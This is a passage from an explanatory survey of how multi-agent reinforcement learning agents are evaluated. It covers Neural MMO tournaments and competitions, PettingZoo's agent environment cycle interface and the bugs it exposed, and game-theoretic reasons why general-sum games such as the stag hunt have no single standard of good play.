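The same problem arises within a single training run. In 2021, Suarez and colleagues found that lifetimes rose while agents learned to forage, then fell when they learned to fight. Lifetimes fell even though the agents had become more capable, because the agents around them had improved too. As in Hide-and-Seek, tracking several statistics helped show this progress, since the average level of armour kept rising throughout.

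Two scripted bots from the 2021 paper show how misleading lifetime can be as a measure of skill. The forager searches for food and water and ignores other agents. The fighter searches the same way, but also attacks agents that seem weaker and flees from stronger ones. The paper reports each bot's average lifetime among copies of itself and its skill rating from tournaments in which different policies share a world.

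| Bot | Lifetime among copies, small maps | Lifetime among copies, large maps | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager | 252 steps | 3,224 steps | 900 |
| Fighter | 77 steps | 426 steps | 1,500 |

When each policy plays only among copies of itself, the forager lives more than three times as long as the fighter on small maps and more than seven times as long on large ones. In tournaments, the fighter ranks far above the forager, on a scale where a 100-point lead corresponds to a 95 per cent win rate. Tournaments rank policies by task reward, which may not be lifetime, but this difference does not seem to explain the reversal, because the forager also scores higher on game achievements among copies of itself on small maps (7.56 against 3.45).

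Agents do better in a world of foragers than in a world of fighters, but a forager does badly once fighters arrive. In a general-sum game, a test among copies therefore measures what kind of society a policy produces, while a tournament measures how the policy does among others. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, the test among copies would be uninformative because all policies would tie. Suarez and colleagues recommend copies for studying group behaviour and tournaments for comparing algorithms.

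### Server merges

The tournament idea goes back to the 2019 paper. Companies that run online games sometimes close one server and move its players to another. Suarez and colleagues used this "server merge" as a test. They trained populations in separate experiments, put two of them in the same world and compared how long the members of each survived. Both groups faced the same map and the same crowd, so their survival times were comparable.

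The researchers ran four experiments, with maximum population caps of 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents. Each experiment used 100 worlds, and each world's cap was a random number up to that maximum. The agents in the smallest experiment all shared one neural network, while the larger experiments had two, four and eight networks, with up to 16 agents per network. In the merged worlds, the agents from the larger experiment always lived longer, even when the researchers varied the number of agents in the test. As a check on the method, they also merged populations trained with combat and populations that had only foraged. The combat-trained populations won easily when combat was switched on.

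Suarez and colleagues conclude that crowding makes agents more competent. But the number of networks rose together with the population cap, so exposure to different kinds of agent could also explain the result. Agents in the smallest experiment had only met copies of themselves, while those in the largest had met seven other kinds and may have done better in a merged world because they were used to strangers. The amount of training is a less likely explanation, because each network trained on the same number of lifetimes, and the networks in larger experiments learned from smaller batches, which should have been a handicap.

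The 2021 paper has some evidence that crowding itself affects what agents learn. In a version without combat, Suarez and colleagues trained agents for a day with populations capped at 4, 32 and 256, and the agents lived 89, 144 and 227 steps on average. Agents from small populations had learned to forage only near their starting point, and they starved when tested with more agents on the map.

A merge shows which of two populations does better in a particular mixture, but a third population might beat the winner while losing to the population the winner beat. Comparing lifetimes within one world also hides any change that affects everyone. For example, an aggressive population wins the merge if it halves its own lifetime and cuts the other's to a quarter.

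### Two competitions in 2022

Public competitions tested agents alongside a much wider variety of other agents. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) reports on a challenge at the 2022 IJCAI conference that drew 1,679 submissions. Each entry controlled a team of eight agents in a world with 15 other teams. Over 1,024 steps, teams earned points for exploring, foraging, finding equipment and defeating other agents. Each goal was worth 4, 10 or 21 points, depending on the hardest level any team member reached, so the maximum was 84.

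Entries first faced teams built by the organisers, in three stages of rising difficulty. Any entry that scored at least 25 points in the first stage could also play other entries in a separate track.

| Stage | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scripted fighters, foragers and random walkers | 48 teams qualified |
| 2 | Trained agents that each acted alone | 20 teams won some matches, and 16 went on |
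| 3 | Trained teams with one network choosing for all eight members | 7 teams won some matches, and 6 were clearly better than the built-in team |
| Open track | 15 other entries | Ranking by TrueSkill |

Against built-in teams, the score was the share of ten matches that an entry won. With so few matches, an entry that wins 80% of the time has about a one-in-nine chance of winning all ten, and entrants could submit repeatedly. The open track's final evaluation used about 1,000 matches per entry. Chen and colleagues ranked these entries with TrueSkill, which accounts for the strength of the opposition. They did not use average points because an entry that easily beats weak teams but loses badly to strong ones can have the same average as one that does fairly well against everybody.

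Some entries ranked high in the first or second stage but fell in the open track, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Results in the third stage were much closer to those in the open track. This comparison uses the points of the top five entries, so it suggests that the two tests were about equally hard, but not that they would rank every entry alike. The top five were two rule-based entries, two learned ones and a hybrid, according to Chen and colleagues' shorter conference paper.

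The second challenge, at NeurIPS 2022, used version 1.6 and had a simpler aim. The team that survived longest got 10 points, and the next seven got 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. A team also got half a point for each agent it killed (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023, *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*).

Under the original reward all agents could do well together, but the competition's score removed most of that common interest. The survival points in a match always add up to 32, however long the teams live, so one team can gain them only if another loses them. Two teams that live longer by sparing each other gain nothing unless they also outlast a third team. Only the points for kills could change the match's total score. Any ranking has a similar effect, including the TrueSkill leaderboards and the server merge, because not everyone can move up at once.

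Entrants played built-in teams in two stages, scripted teams in the first and trained teams in the second. The trained teams came in three styles, which the organisers called reckless, ruthless and coward. Twenty-two entrants won all ten of their matches in the first stage, but only three did so in the second. Entries that qualified then played at least 1,000 matches against each other.

An entry called Vanilla did well against the scripted teams but poorly against the trained teams and in the open track. Most other entries also changed rank between tracks, but realikun came first in every one. Liu and colleagues explain that most entrants avoided fights to protect their survival points, which let an aggressive team grow much stronger than the rest. That advantage came partly from the others' caution, but realikun also beat the organisers' teams, so its success did not depend on one particular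 set of opponents.

### The 2023 competition and its fixed tasks

By 2023 the developers, Suárez and colleagues, doubted that survival was a good goal. They wrote that such a broad objective always favoured a few dominant strategies, and that even the best entries had not learned to use all of the game's systems. They redefined good performance as the ability to carry out new tasks.

*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes the test of this idea. At the start of each episode, every agent receives a task, such as reaching a place, earning money in the market or defeating other agents. A language model turns the task's program code into a list of numbers, which the agent's network takes as an input. Entrants had 1,297 tasks for training, many of them easy. The organisers then scored the agents on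 63 evaluation tasks, most of them hard. The training and evaluation tasks overlap by 22.3 per cent if only the type of condition counts, and by 2.1 per cent if the details must also match.

Entrants could use the equivalent of eight hours on one A100 GPU and 12 CPU cores. The organisers supplied a baseline model with 3.9 million parameters. They retrained the top five entries from scratch to check the results, and four kept their rank and matched or beat their earlier performance. The other, Mori, did somewhat worse than before, which Choe and colleagues attribute to the random seed.

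The evaluation had two parts. In the first, copies of a single entry controlled all 128 agents. In the second, nine entries shared each world and controlled 14 agents each, and an untrained model controlled the other two. Each score is the percentage of evaluation tasks that the agents completed.

| Entry | Among its own copies | With other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.09 | 25.21 |
| Yao Feng | 16.56 | 24.88 |
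| Saidinesh | 10.65 | 12.56 |
| Mori | 8.84 | 10.61 |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.14 | 10.07 |
| Baseline | 5.98 | 6.39 |

Takeru and Yao Feng shared first place. In the second part, each entry had 25,200 attempts at completing a task, counting every agent in every episode. With that many attempts, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.33 points, so a tie was reasonable.

A task score is easier to interpret than a lifetime, because 25 per cent means that the agents did a quarter of what they had to do. But it still depends on the other agents. Takeru's agents were the same in both evaluations, yet their score rose by almost half when most of their neighbours came from other entries. Choe and colleagues explain that strong agents get in each other's way, so a strong entry's score falls most when it is surrounded by copies of itself. Some of the rise may come from the maps, since the first evaluation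 used four and the second drew on 256. The comparison with the baseline also depends on the setting. The top entry scored four times as high as the baseline in the shared worlds, which is the report's headline figure, but 2.9 times as high among copies.

The six entries ranked in the same order in both parts, a better result than the reshuffled rankings of 2022. However, most of the gaps between them were large, and they were the leading entries rather than a cross-section of the field. The tasks may also measure survival more than they appear to. Across 86 submissions, the rankings by tasks completed and by average lifespan had a correlation of 0.91. A strong correlation is natural because an agent has to stay alive to finish a long task, but it limits how much the task score can reflect other skills.

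Individual tasks also gave agents little reason to cooperate, and the competition did not test cooperation even though the game allowed it. Both winning entries disabled the actions for giving items or gold to other agents. Takeru's developers did so because teamwork played no part in the competition. Suárez and colleagues had planned team tasks but postponed them because of the limits of existing learning software.

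Fixed tasks measure how often an agent carries out instructions alongside a particular set of other agents, whereas the original aim was to learn how well it lives among others. Two laboratories can compare task scores only if they also use the same maps and the same other agents. The competitions made this possible by releasing trained agents, including a pool of 20 policies from the IJCAI challenge and the top entries from 2023. Researchers can test a new agent alongside these, although its score may not carry over to a different population. Tests with held-out background populations build on this idea by keeping the other agents hidden during training.

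### Neural MMO in 2026

Neural MMO is now part of PufferLib, an open-source library that Suarez develops through his company, PufferAI. *Meta MMO* (2024) turned version 2 into a set of smaller games, some for individuals and some for teams, and trained one agent to play several of them. Neural MMO 3, written in C, followed. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes a training run of 640 billion steps, which took 80 hours on six consumer graphics cards and amounted to about 12,000 years of play. In April 2026, PufferLib's list of *available environments* still included the game, with a speed of about 300,000 steps per second.

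PufferAI mainly uses Neural MMO to develop faster training methods. Its *PufferLib 3.0* describes Neural MMO as one of the harder games on which the company tests larger networks, after early experiments on simple arcade games. Other researchers still plan to use it. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), which studies agents also rewarded for the success of their genetic relatives, names Neural MMO as the main setting for future work on cooperation.

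The new speed also makes evaluation faster. A thousand matches of the 2022 kind, with 128 agents and 1,024 steps each, total 131 million agent steps. Simulating them would take one processor core 36 to 46 hours at the old software's 800 to 1,000 steps per second, but takes about seven minutes at 300,000 steps per second. Large tournaments therefore take little time to simulate, and the harder part is choosing which agents should play in them.

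## PettingZoo and the software interface between agents and games

Agents from different laboratories can play in one tournament only if their programs connect to the game in the same way. An environment interface is the set of commands through which a learning program and a game exchange observations, actions and rewards. With a common interface, researchers can run one algorithm on many games, or many algorithms on one game, without rewriting code for each pair.

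The usual interface for single agents is OpenAI's Gym. Its `reset` command starts an episode and returns the first observation. Its `step` command takes the agent's action and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. In *PettingZoo*, Terry, Black and colleagues (2021) reported that 669 software packages depended on Gym, but only five multi-agent learning libraries had many users. They built PettingZoo as a multi-agent counterpart to Gym, and first had to decide what `step` should do when several agents are playing.

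### Acting all at once, or moving through a tree

Most multi-agent software was based on the partially observable stochastic game (also called the partially observable Markov game), in which all players act, observe and receive rewards at the same time. RLlib, a general learning library, implements this model by extending Gym's `step`. The program submits a list of actions labelled by agent and gets back lists of observations and rewards labelled the same way.

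Requiring every agent to act at each step works badly for chess, where the program has to submit a dummy action for the player whose turn it isn't. It is also awkward when agents die or new ones arrive, as in Neural MMO, because the per-agent lists change length during an episode. And since each agent's rewards arrive as a single total, a researcher can't tell which event produced which part.

Terry and colleagues also object that game code rarely moves everyone at once. Suppose Alice and Bob both try to step onto the same empty square. If the code processes Alice first, she gets the square, and Bob's observation is out of date by the time the code reaches his move. If Alice wins every tie because her name comes first in a list, the game has what programmers call a race condition, where the outcome depends on a programming detail that is not in the rules.

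The other common model is the extensive-form game, which represents a game as a tree. Each branch is a possible action, and each path from the root to a leaf is a complete sequence of play. An extra player, called Nature or Chance, makes the random moves, such as dealing cards. OpenSpiel, a DeepMind library with a large collection of board and card games, bases its interface on this model. Before each move, the user's program checks whether it belongs to chance. If it does, the program gets the possible outcomes with their probabilities, draws one and applies it. Otherwise it gets the current player's legal actions and applies the one the policy chooses.

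Terry and colleagues consider this too complicated for beginners. They also note that the formal definition gives rewards only at the end of a game, whereas reinforcement learning often needs them during play. OpenSpiel's interface also did not handle continuous actions, such as a steering angle, though game trees allow them. The Farama Foundation's *AEC API* page, in PettingZoo's current documentation, warns that drawing chance moves by hand can lead to mistakes.

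The tree does, however, have an advantage for evaluation. In a small game, a program that can list every chance outcome and its probability can calculate a policy's expected return exactly. With a Gym-style interface, the program gets one outcome at a time and has to estimate the return from many episodes.

### The agent environment cycle

PettingZoo's own model is the agent environment cycle, or AEC, in which agents act one at a time. The basic loop looks like this:

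```python
env.reset()
for player in env.agent_iter():
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.last()
    if terminated or truncated:
        env.step(None)
    else:
        env.step(policies[player](obs))
```

`agent_iter` gives the name of the next agent to act, so the learning code doesn't need to track the turn order or which agents are still alive. `last` returns that agent's observation and the reward it has collected since its previous turn. It also returns whether play has ended for that agent under the rules (termination) or because of a time limit (truncation). `step` then submits the agent's action.

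In a game of several rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The loop first reaches player A, who picks rock. The environment stores this choice and gives no reward yet. The loop then reaches player B, who picks paper without seeing A's choice. The environment now has both choices, so it gives A −1 and B +1. A's program receives the −1 from `last` on A's next turn.

The formal model describes each turn with a few functions. When agent $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $T_i(s, a)$, with no randomness. All chance events belong to an extra "environment" agent, whose turn moves the game from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s, s')$. Another function, $\nu(s, i, a, j)$, gives the probability that agent $j$ acts next, which covers games like Uno, where a card can skip a player or reverse the order. The reward function is

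$$R_i(s, j, a, s', r)$$

which is the probability that agent $i$ receives reward $r$ when agent $j$ takes action $a$ and the state changes from $s$ to $s'$. Because $j$ is part of the function, every reward belongs to a particular agent's move or to the environment's.

### What the equivalence proof establishes

Terry and colleagues prove that every partially observable stochastic game has an equivalent AEC game, and the reverse. To turn a simultaneous game with $N$ players into an AEC game, they add the players' chosen actions to the state:

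$$s_{\text{AEC}} = (s, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$$

Each player takes a turn to fill in its own action, and nothing else changes. Observations depend only on $s$, so no player sees what the others have chosen. After $N$ turns, the environment agent applies all the actions at once and gives out the rewards. One step of a three-player game therefore takes four AEC steps, and the states, observations and rewards have the same probabilities as before. Terry and colleagues compare this to a card game in which players put their cards face down one after another and then turn them all over together.

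In the other direction, a turn-based game becomes a simultaneous-move game if the state records whose turn it is and the game ignores everyone else's actions. The PettingZoo paper describes these dummy actions as clumsy for chess, but they are enough for a proof.

The proof shows that the two models can describe the same games, so the case for AEC depends on whether it helps programmers avoid mistakes. Terry and colleagues argue that it does, citing two bugs from widely used environments.

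### Cleanup and the order of the agents

Cleanup is a mixed-motive game on a grid. Agents earn reward by collecting apples, but apples appear only if somebody cleans the river. An agent cleans by firing a beam up to five tiles ahead, along with two parallel beams that start from the tiles on either side of the agent. Each beam passes over clean tiles, cleans the first dirty tile it reaches, and stops there.

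In an open-source version of the game from 2019, the code fired the agents' beams in the same order at every step. Suppose one dirty tile lies behind another and both agents fire, but only one agent is positioned to reach the far tile. If that agent fires second, the other agent has already cleaned the near tile, so the second beam passes over it and cleans the far one. If that agent fires first, its beam stops at the near tile and the far tile stays dirty. Swapping the agents' labels therefore changes the number of clean tiles from two to one, even though the positions and actions are the same.

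The code chose at random when two agents wanted the same space, but the programmers overlooked the beams, and the bug went unnoticed for years. Terry and colleagues did not measure its effect on learning, but the order of agents in the list could affect a match between two algorithms. Repeating each match with the order reversed would average out some of the bias, but agents would still act on outdated observations.

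According to Terry and colleagues, an AEC interface prevents this class of bug entirely, which is true if agents really take turns, because the second agent sees that the near tile is clean before it chooses. But taking turns changes the game by letting the second agent respond to the first, which would let it win every round of rock-paper-scissors. If the environment hides the choices until every agent has made one, the game stays simultaneous, but the code still has to apply the choices in some order, and a programmer can still write it so that the order affects the outcome.

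### Pursuit and the misplaced reward

In Pursuit, eight pursuer agents chase 30 evaders that move at random on a grid. Each pursuer sees a 7-by-7 square around itself. Each pursuer that helps surround an evader on every side gets a reward of 5, and the edge of the map can block a side in place of a pursuer.

In the original code, the pursuers moved, then the evaders moved, and then the code checked for captures. Pursuers could therefore make the right moves and earn nothing because of what an evader did afterwards. According to Terry and colleagues, the problem was that the pursuers' reward mixed the result of their own moves with the result of an evader's random move. They do not consider the evaders' later move a bug in itself. The mixing was hard to see when the code returned a single total, but became clear once they had to assign each reward to a particular turn. Swapping two lines of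 code fixed it.

They then trained agents four times with each version of the reward, using two algorithms. With Ape-X DQN, a large-scale version of DQN, average total reward was 22.03 per cent higher after the repair, and every repaired run beat its faulty counterpart. With PPO, it was 16.12 per cent higher. Some of this difference may come from scoring rather than learning, because the repair also changed when the code counted captures. Testing both groups of trained agents under the same reward rule would separate the two effects.

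The bug affected the two algorithms unequally, so it could have changed which one looked better. Suppose PPO had scored 103 in the faulty version and Ape-X DQN 100. With the measured gains, fixing the bug would raise PPO to 119.6 and Ape-X DQN to 122.0, reversing the ranking. Any PPO lead below about 5 per cent would be reversed. In fact, Ape-X DQN was already the best method on Pursuit, and with four runs per version, the gap between the two gains may be partly chance. Still, a faulty environment can distort a comparison before anyone chooses a metric or an opponent, and running more matches will not correct it.

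PettingZoo has had bugs of its own. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) record a major error in what Pursuit's agents could observe, which was fixed in January 2021. They describe the environment as "now learnable" after a partial redesign that December. In December 2022, developers found that Waterworld, another pursuit game, was adding rewards to the wrong pursuer. The AEC model makes it easier to trace where a reward came from, but programmers can still assign rewards incorrectly.

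To keep results comparable, the Farama Foundation ends each environment's name with a version number, such as `_v3`, and raises it after any change that might affect learning. Researchers therefore need to report the version number as well as the name of the game when they publish a score.

### The 63 environments of the 2021 release

The version of PettingZoo presented at the NeurIPS 2021 conference had 63 environments in six families. Its developers wrote one family and collected the others from existing projects. Three of the families, MPE, MAgent and SISL, were popular but unmaintained, and needed a lot of repair before they would run.

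| Family | Contents | How the players' interests relate |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Multiplayer versions of 1970s and 1980s console games, such as Boxing and Space Invaders | Mostly competitive, some mixed, one cooperative |
| Butterfly | Five new graphical games, such as Pistonball, where pistons together push a ball to the left | Cooperative, except for a debugging game whose agents never interact |
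| Classic | Board and card games, including chess, Go, poker and Uno | Mostly competitive |
| MAgent | Grid worlds for very large numbers of agents | Mostly battles and other contests |
| MPE | Nine particle worlds | Cooperative, competitive or team against team |
| SISL | Pursuit, Waterworld and Multiwalker, where walking robots carry a package together | Cooperative |

Most of the 63 environments are competitive, so the developers made the Butterfly games cooperative. Terry's doctoral thesis (2023) classifies the 18 cartridges used for PettingZoo's Atari environments and labels only four as mixing competition and cooperation: Joust, Mario Bros, Space Invaders and Wizard of Wor. Thirteen are competitive, and Entombed has a competitive mode and a cooperative one. PettingZoo's interface can represent any general-sum game, but its original collection had few in which the same two players both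 share interests and compete.

### Who maintains the code in 2026

The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that develops open-source tools for reinforcement learning, now maintains PettingZoo along with Gymnasium, the successor to Gym. Its *About* page lists 12 core members and more than 800 contributors. When it launched, the foundation argued that researchers need a neutral organisation to maintain environments, because separate copies of the code diverge and results stop being comparable. For example, the two versions of MPE's physical deception reward the adversary differently.

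The latest version in PettingZoo's release notes is 1.26.1, a mostly maintenance release from 27 April 2026. The collection of environments has shrunk since 2021. In 2022 the developers removed Prison and Prospector from the Butterfly family, and backgammon, checkers, Mahjong and the card game Dou Dizhu from the Classic family. They also removed MAgent that October. Version 1.26.0, released a day before 1.26.1, removed MPE and Waterworld.

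MPE and MAgent continue as separate Farama projects, MPE2 and MAgent2. The Farama Foundation's *MPE (moved to MPE2)* page says that the old import command now produces an error and that most users only need to install MPE2 and change the import. The *MAgent (moved to MAgent2)* page gives similar instructions. Both packages still use PettingZoo's interfaces, so existing learning code should work with them. MPE2 is under active development, with three main releases between April and September 2026 and new cooperative scenarios in which agents form a line or a circle.

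PettingZoo has a second interface, in which all living agents act at once. The developers added it because calling Python code separately for each agent is slow, and they expected serious delays with well over 10,000 agents. The Farama Foundation's *Parallel API* page describes the current version. A converter can turn an AEC game into this form only if the game updates once, after every agent has acted. The simultaneous interface is faster, but it brings back the risk of race conditions that AEC was meant to reduce.

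### What PettingZoo leaves to its users

PettingZoo standardises how a program submits actions and how it receives observations, rewards and the signal that an episode has ended. Researchers still have to choose the opponents and partners, the number of episodes, the role each agent plays and the statistic to report.

Terry's thesis tests trained Atari agents against an opponent that acts at random, in 21 games and game modes. In six of these, it also tests them against the cartridge's built-in computer player. The random player is the only opponent in the other 15, so those results are weak evidence of skill.

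The PettingZoo paper offers less for competitive play. Terry and colleagues trained reference agents only for the Butterfly games, where PPO reached optimal play in Pistonball and Cooperative Pong. For the other families, they referred readers to the papers that introduced them. This fits Li and colleagues' complaint about missing evaluation tools and reference algorithms, at least for the original release.

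Every MPE2 environment can now also return statistics for evaluation, such as the number of captures, though this option is off by default. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) for version 1.0.0 explain that the option was added because rewards in these environments generally do not show how effective a policy is.

Terry and colleagues suggested, as future work, a service where agents from different researchers could play each other in competitive games. A common interface makes such a service technically possible, and the service would give researchers opponents they had not trained themselves. The Farama Foundation's *Projects* page lists no such service. Anyone who built one would still have to decide which agents to pair and how to rank them from the results, and in a general-sum game they would first have to decide what counts as playing well.

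## Why a general-sum game has no single standard of good play

General-sum games have no accepted standard of good play like the one for two-player zero-sum games, which rests on the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem's guarantees do not carry over even to the stag hunt, which has only two players with two actions each.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. A player who always shows heads can lose every round to an opponent who notices. A player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability averages zero whatever the opponent does. The opponent can do the same, so neither player can guarantee an average above zero, and zero is the value of the game.

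For any two-player zero-sum game, let $u(x, y)$ be the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses policy $x$ and the second uses $y$. The first player wants this number to be high and the second wants it to be low. The minimax theorem for finite games is

$$\max_x \min_y u(x, y) = \min_y \max_x u(x, y) = v$$

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee. The middle is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first player to. Because the two are equal, the game has a single value $v$.

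A short argument shows what this means for equilibria. Suppose $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both Nash equilibria. Then

$$u(x, y) \ge u(x', y) \ge u(x', y') \ge u(x, y') \ge u(x, y)$$

The first and third steps hold because $x$ is a best response to $y$, and $x'$ to $y'$. The second and fourth hold because $y'$ is a best response to $x'$, and $y$ to $x$. In a zero-sum game, the second player's best responses minimize the first player's payoff. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the payoffs in it are equal.

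Every equilibrium therefore has the same payoff. Equilibrium policies are also interchangeable, so the payoff is still $v$ when the player and its opponent use policies from different equilibria. An equilibrium policy is safe because no opponent can push the player's payoff below $v$.

A researcher can therefore judge a policy on its own, by how far its worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game. This standard measures how safe a policy is rather than how well it exploits weak opponents. In matching pennies, the random policy wins nothing on average against an opponent who always shows heads, although a less cautious player could exploit the pattern and win every round.

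### How the stag hunt breaks each guarantee

In Skyrms's stag hunt, two hunters who both hunt stag get 4 each, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and a hare is always worth 3. Besides the two equilibria in which nobody randomises, the game has a mixed one. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag gives an expected $4p$ and hunting hare gives 3. These are equal when $p = 3/4$, so in the mixed equilibrium each hunter hunts stag with probability 3/4.

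| Equilibrium | Payoff to each hunter | Worst case for a hunter who uses this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Both hunt hare | 3 | 3 |
| Both hunt stag with probability 3/4 | 3 | 0.75 |

The game has no single value, because its equilibria have payoffs of 4 or 3, and its equilibrium policies are not interchangeable. If one hunter follows the stag equilibrium and the other follows the hare equilibrium, both are playing equilibrium policies, but the stag hunter gets 0. Diplomacy agents that learned incompatible conventions in separate training runs have the same problem on a larger scale.

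The proof fails at its second and fourth steps. In the stag hunt, the best response to a player who hunts stag is to hunt stag too, which raises that player's payoff instead of lowering it.

Hunting hare is still a safe policy because it guarantees 3, but it earns one point less than hunting stag whenever the partner hunts stag. The worst case is also less plausible than in a zero-sum game, because a partner who hunts hare to hurt a stag hunter lowers its own payoff from 4 to 3.

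The mixed equilibrium is an even odder standard. Each hunter hunts the stag with the probability that leaves the other indifferent, so raising the value of a shared stag from 4 to 6 would lower that probability to 1/2. Yet NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone, is zero at all three equilibria.

The two hunters agree on which equilibrium is best, but the players in the battle of the sexes do not. In that game, two people want to spend the evening together, though one prefers opera and the other football. If both go to the opera, the opera lover gets 2 and the football fan gets 1. These payoffs are reversed if both go to the football, and each gets nothing if they go to different places. Garrido-Merchán computes that the mixed equilibrium gives each of them only 0.67, because they go to different places five times in nine. An algorithm that "converged to a Nash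 equilibrium" in this game may therefore get a payoff of 0.67, 1 or 2.

Adding players to a two-player zero-sum game breaks its guarantees, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose a bystander with no choices to make loses whatever the two hunters gain. The bystander gets −8 when both hunt stag, −6 when both hunt hare and −3 when they split up. The game is now zero-sum, but the hunters have the same choices and equilibria as before. The survival points in the 2022 Neural MMO competition always added up to the same total, but the minimax standard still did not apply because each match had many teams. An exception is a game made up of separate contests between pairs of players, with payoffs that sum to zero overall. According to Garrido-Merchán, such games keep most of the good properties of the two-player case.

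### Why longer games have more equilibria

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Garrido-Merchán uses these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so a single round has only one equilibrium, in which both defect and score 1. This changes if the players meet repeatedly, because each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

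Suppose both players use a policy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. With discount factor $\gamma$, cooperating throughout is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting now brings 5 at once and then 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds when $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, punishes more mildly and needs $\gamma$ to be at least 2/3. At 0.6, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 7.5 by always cooperating but 7.81 by alternating between defection and cooperation.

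The folk theorem generalises this idea. Garrido-Merchán gives the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986. It applies to a finite game repeated forever, in which all players see all past actions and a shared random signal. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. The theorem covers every combination of average payoffs that the players could produce together and that gives each of them more than its minmax value. For each such combination, some equilibrium gives the players exactly those payoffs if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. This equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that its policies remain an equilibrium after every possible history, so its threats are credible. The theorem also requires the set of these combinations to have as many dimensions as the game has players.

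In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the minmax value is 1, so patient players can sustain payoffs of 3 each, 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other, or anything in between. Knowing that two agents reached an equilibrium of this game therefore rules out few of the possible payoffs.

Repetition does not remove the difficulty of the stag hunt but recreates it. Skyrms shows this by allowing only two policies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger and constant defection. With the payoffs above and $\gamma = 0.6$, the totals are:

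| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **Always defect** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Each player's best response is now to do whatever the other player does, as in the stag hunt. The game had a single, bad equilibrium and now also has a good one, which the players can reach only if they trust each other.

Episodes on the platforms do end, and if both players in a prisoner's dilemma know which round is last, they defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But this argument works only if a single round has just one equilibrium, and a round of the stag hunt has several. Over 25 rounds, the default length of an MPE episode, the hunters could agree in advance on stag or hare for each round, and any such schedule is an equilibrium. There are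 more than 33 million schedules, with totals from 75 to 100 for each hunter.

Threats add still more equilibria. Suppose two players, Ann and Bob, plan a five-round stag hunt in which Ann hunts stag and Bob hunts hare in the first round, then both hunt stag. If either departs from the plan, both hunt hare for the rest of the game. Under the plan, Ann gets 0 in the first round and 4 in each later round, for a total of 16. If she hunts hare in the first round instead, she gets 3 in every round, for a total of 15. Bob gets 19 by following the plan and 16 if he hunts stag with Ann in the first round. The plan is therefore an equilibrium, although the first-round choices would not be an equilibrium in a one-round game.

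Players in a Markov game have even more ways to make their behaviour depend on the past. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) states that most partially observable Markov games of reasonable complexity have infinitely many Nash equilibria, some arbitrarily bad.

Experimental settings can therefore determine which outcomes are possible before any learning starts. An agent that cannot remember earlier rounds can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while one bit of memory is enough for grim trigger. Garrido-Merchán adds that an experiment that finds defection at $\gamma = 0.4$ and cooperation at $\gamma = 0.6$ may have measured the threshold of 1/2 rather than a property of the learning algorithm. A fair comparison of two algorithms on cooperation must give both the same memory and discount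 factor.

### Rules for choosing among equilibria

Game theorists have tried to get a single answer by adding a rule that selects one equilibrium. One such rule, payoff dominance, selects an equilibrium that gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibria do. In the stag hunt this is the stag equilibrium, where each player gets 4 instead of 3.

Risk dominance, a rule due to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, multiplies what each player would lose at an equilibrium if only that player switched, and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. At the stag equilibrium, each hunter would lose 1 by switching to hare, so the product is 1. At the hare equilibrium, each would lose 3 by switching to stag, so the product is 9 and the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. Hare is also the better choice for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either. The two rules agree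 only if a shared stag is worth more than 6.

Learning with small random errors tends to favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a large population whose members meet at random, hunting stag is worthwhile only if at least three-quarters of the others do it. If everyone hunts stag, errors by just over a quarter of the population are enough to make hare the better choice, whereas more than three-quarters would have to switch by mistake to make stag better once everyone hunts hare. Errors by that many members at once are much rarer, so the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

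Garrido-Merchán calculates the effect for two players who take turns revising their choice and usually, but not always, pick the action that pays more. The calculation uses a milder stag hunt, in which a lone stag hunter still gets 1. With a moderate level of noise in their choices, both players hunt hare 85 per cent of the time and both hunt stag 12 per cent of the time. As the noise shrinks, the share for hare approaches 100 per cent. More training would not help these players, because the learning process makes the worse equilibrium more likely.

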